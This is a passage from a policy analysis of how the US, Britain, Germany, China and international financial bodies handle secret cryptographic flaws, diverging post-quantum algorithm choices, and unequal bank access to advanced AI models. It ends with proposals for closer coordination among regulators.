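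The US government chooses between the two through a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the Treasury. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, whether the maker can fix it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote. They reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. The Treasury can represent the interests of American banks, but no foreign government or international body is on the board.

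GCHQ published its own procedure in 2018. The starting assumption is that telling the maker about a flaw is best, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the decisions. But GCHQ may skip the full procedure for a flaw that a partner has already considered and shared. If that exception applied in December, Britain would have relied on the American decision.

Both procedures suit software flaws better than mathematical ones, which banks need years to remove. It isn't public whether either government used its procedure for the December findings. VandeHei reports that the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected. This suggests that officials largely put protecting networks first, though the NSA kept the details secret.

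Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. It also bars people who find unpublished flaws from sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who found a weakness in a payment program could therefore warn its foreign maker but not the foreign banks that use it.

The American arrangements may become stricter. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that the NSA might also get a first look at findings and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work, although VandeHei wrote the same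 day that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the proposals to two unnamed people, so they may change. A guaranteed first look would let the NSA assess each weakness before any bank supervisor heard of it.

### Different methods and dates

The United States, Britain and the European Commission all want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, so governments agree on the general direction more than Moloney's remark might suggest. They differ on which methods to accept, whether to combine old and new ones, and how quickly to finish.

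| Country and authority | Agreeing on keys | Signatures | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NSA rules for national security systems | ML-KEM, largest version | ML-DSA, largest version, plus special methods for software updates | Not required |
| Germany, BSI | ML-KEM, FrodoKEM, Classic McEliece | ML-DSA, SLH-DSA | Recommended |
| South Korea, winners of the national competition in January 2025 | SMAUG-T, NTRU+ | HAETAE, AIMer | Depends on later rules |
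| China | Worldwide call for new methods opened in February 2025 | Same call | Not settled |

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, still favours hybrids. Its *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) describes them as a central measure during a transition lasting until 2035. The EU is trying to keep its members' choices similar. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published a draft third version of its list of agreed cryptographic methods, according to Design & Reuse's *ENISA publishes draft of Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms version 3*.

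China's choice seems likely to cause the most trouble for an international bank. Chinese banks already use the country's own older methods, such as the SM2 signature, so a foreign bank that operates there has to support both Chinese and international methods and is used to doing so. During the migration, though, it would have to replace both sets at once, probably with different security modules and suppliers.

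Connections between countries are easier. If a bank in Seoul pays a bank in Frankfurt through Swift, both can use whatever signature method the network accepts and keep their national methods at home. The work increases if each country's regulator insists on its own method along the whole route. A gateway between four countries that each use a different signature method would need testing on 16 combinations of incoming and outgoing methods, compared with one if all four used the same method.

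Countries' use of different algorithms could provide a backup, but it offers less protection than the number of algorithms suggests. SMAUG-T and HAETAE rely on module lattices, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do, so a practical version of the attack that Anthropic described in theory might threaten all four. FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece don't use module lattices, so the German list is a better hedge against that attack.

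Distrust is one reason for the separate choices. In 2006 NIST standardised a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that researchers soon suspected of containing a back door for the NSA. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion. Cryptographers from many countries designed the new NIST methods and tried to break them in public, so it would be unfair to suspect these methods on the same grounds. But a government that remembers the episode may be reluctant to rely on American assurances about a weakness it isn't allowed to see.

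The official deadlines also differ by a few years, and the December warning may spread them further apart. Germany's October guideline calls for an inventory by the end of 2026 and sets a target in 2030, according to *Germany PQC Guideline* (Ivezic, 2026). German authorities have not ruled out shorter deadlines since the American warning, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026), while Britain has kept its dates. In March, Google had already moved its recommended deadline to 2029, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026).

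Other countries can also infer something about what a government knows from the deadline it sets. If Germany brought its deadline forward to 2028, a supervisor in Brazil could not easily tell whether Germany had learned of a serious threat or was just being careful. The supervisor might copy the date without good reason or ignore a warning that mattered.

### Unequal access to the strongest models

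Banks need capable AI models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and American companies make many of the best ones. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners it named. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

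Some institutions outside the United States have also had access to advanced models, including those in the Bank of England's forum. No public count by country seems to exist, so the size of the gap in access is uncertain. Banks in poorer countries are probably the last to get access.

The US government also affects who gets a model and when. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. There may be good safety reasons for this, but a Japanese bank that plans its defences around an American model depends on decisions that its own supervisor can't influence and may not hear about.

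A delay in getting access to a model does more harm to software a bank wrote itself than to software many banks share. If JPMorgan Chase finds a flaw in a common database program and reports it, a bank in Jakarta can install the same patch. But no other bank will search the Jakarta bank's own payment software. If a model would have found 50 serious flaws there, all 50 remain until the bank gets access, and an attacker with a similar model could find one first.

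The restrictions the NSA is considering could widen the gap. US security clearances generally go only to American citizens, so a Swiss or Indian bank would have trouble joining approved work on cryptography. Limits on commercial users are meant to stop attackers, but they might also stop a bank from using a model to look for mathematical weaknesses in a cryptographic method it relies on. The bank could instead run a less capable open-weight model on its own computers.

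### What the international bodies have agreed

Several financial committees deal with cyber risk, and many of them include rival states. Their members have agreed on how firms should prepare for failures and report them, which does not require anyone to reveal secrets.

| Who adopted it | Agreement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | FIRE, a common format for reporting incidents, April 2025 | Voluntary; national authorities choose how much to use |
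| Basel Committee | Principles for banks' operational resilience, March 2021 | Members apply them through their own supervision |
| CPMI, a committee of central banks on payment systems, with IOSCO for securities regulators | Cyber guidance for payment systems and clearing houses, June 2016 | Authorities use it when they oversee these systems |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Paper on supervising insurers' cybersecurity, 2018 | Advice; no new requirements |
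| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Basic elements of cybersecurity, 2016, and the quantum roadmap, January 2026 | Not binding |

A bank that suffers an outage in ten countries may have to send ten reports, giving similar facts in different ways. The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) addresses this by defining about a hundred pieces of information, roughly half of them optional, such as when the incident began, which services failed and whether a supplier was involved. The bank adds to the same record as it learns more. If each country asks 30 questions and 20 of them are common to all ten, answering the common questions only once reduces the total from 300 answers to 120.

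British authorities took FIRE into account when they designed the reporting regime they published in March 2026. The FSB does not appear to have published a list of the countries that have adopted the format. FIRE covers only what a firm tells its own authority, and that authority still decides whether to pass the report to another country. The United States and China could therefore both use the format without sharing incident reports with each other.

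The payment guidance is more demanding. Under it, a payment system should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and finish the day's settlement on time. In 2022 CPMI and IOSCO reported on 37 payment, clearing and similar systems in 29 jurisdictions. Most had implemented the guidance reasonably well, but a small number had recovery plans that did not meet the two-hour aim. International guidance can change what such institutions do.

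The G7's advantage is that its members are allies. It held cross-border exercises in 2019 and 2024 to rehearse authorities' response to a cyberattack, and it appears to be the only body in the table that has proposed dates for changing encryption. But it leaves out Switzerland, the home of UBS, and China, whose largest banks are on the FSB's list of systemically important banks. Its members also have unequal access to intelligence, since France, Germany, Italy and Japan are outside the Five Eyes.

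### Whether finance needs its own channel

The case for leaving the response to the technical agencies is that they have the experts and already talk to one another. Britain learned of a highly classified discovery and could publicly confirm that it was valid within a day of the American announcement. In October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline because of a global threat, and central banks monitored it (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). A separate channel for finance would add people who could leak a secret but could do little to assess it. It might also send banks advice that conflicts with the cybersecurity centre's.

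Taking systems offline has wider consequences for a payment system, however, than for a shop, which loses a day's sales if it shuts its website for a day. A sudden stop in payments can leave banks abroad without money they were counting on. This happened in June 1974, when German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German working day. Other banks had already paid it German marks and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. The failure helped bring about the Basel Committee.

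Forged payment instructions can cross borders just as quickly. In February 2016 hackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and used its Swift connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instructions to pay out nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed blocked most of them, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines and disappeared. The thieves struck over a weekend in Bangladesh, and a public holiday in the Philippines delayed the response there. They used stolen access to a genuine connection and didn't break any encryption, but a forged signature would cause much the same problem for the receiving bank.

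A cybersecurity centre can explain which program or method is unsafe, but it usually can't decide whether a central bank should extend its payment day, lend to banks that are waiting for money, or accept payments authenticated in some other way. Central banks need to settle those questions together and within hours. The case for a financial channel is therefore strong for managing the consequences of an attack but weak for assessing or holding secret findings. FS-ISAC, a private network with members in dozens of countries, already shares threat information within the financial sector, but it can't make decisions for central banks.

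### What closer coordination would consist of

Coordinating the messages to firms that Moloney mentioned is the easiest place to start. A large financial group may own a bank, a broker, an insurer and a stake in a clearing house, so it could receive separate advice from four bodies. Those bodies could instead issue a joint notice with one set of terms, priorities and dates.

A common form for cryptographic inventories would be more useful. The FSB defined the entries for FIRE and could do the same here, covering each cryptographic method and its key size, purpose, supplier and expected replacement date. Supervisors could then add up the results across countries without publishing any bank's weak points, and might spot an equipment shortage that no single supervisor could foresee.

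The bodies could also add a cryptographic warning sign to FIRE. A bank would tick a box when a payment passed its signature check but the apparent sender denied making it. One report would prove little, but ten in a week from banks with the same signature method and no shared supplier would be a reason to consult cryptographers. This would work only if authorities agreed to pool the reports quickly, which FIRE doesn't currently require.

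CPMI, whose members oversee the main payment systems, is the natural body to propose a common date for refusing old signatures on cross-border links. The Basel Committee could tell banks to be ready by then, and IOSCO and the insurance supervisors could tell their firms the same. These bodies could also agree on a short list of acceptable methods, so that a bank wouldn't have to satisfy each country separately. China might want its own methods on the list, and the bodies could allow those for domestic use while still requiring one shared method on links between countries.

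To protect secret information, each central bank could name a few officials with national security clearance whom the country's cybersecurity centre could call at any hour. These officials could then give foreign colleagues an instruction agreed beforehand, such as "switch to the backup method for large payments", without saying what was wrong. The instruction would still reveal that something was wrong, so governments might hesitate to use it. It would also work only between countries that trusted one another enough to act without an explanation, and several FSB members don't have that trust.

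Most of this fits within the FSB's existing role of helping standard-setters work together, but it would have to compete with other topics for attention. The FSB's recent reports to the G20 dealt with AI, stablecoins and modernising rulebooks, according to Wood (2026), in *Q&A*. Members would have to agree to put encryption on the agenda.
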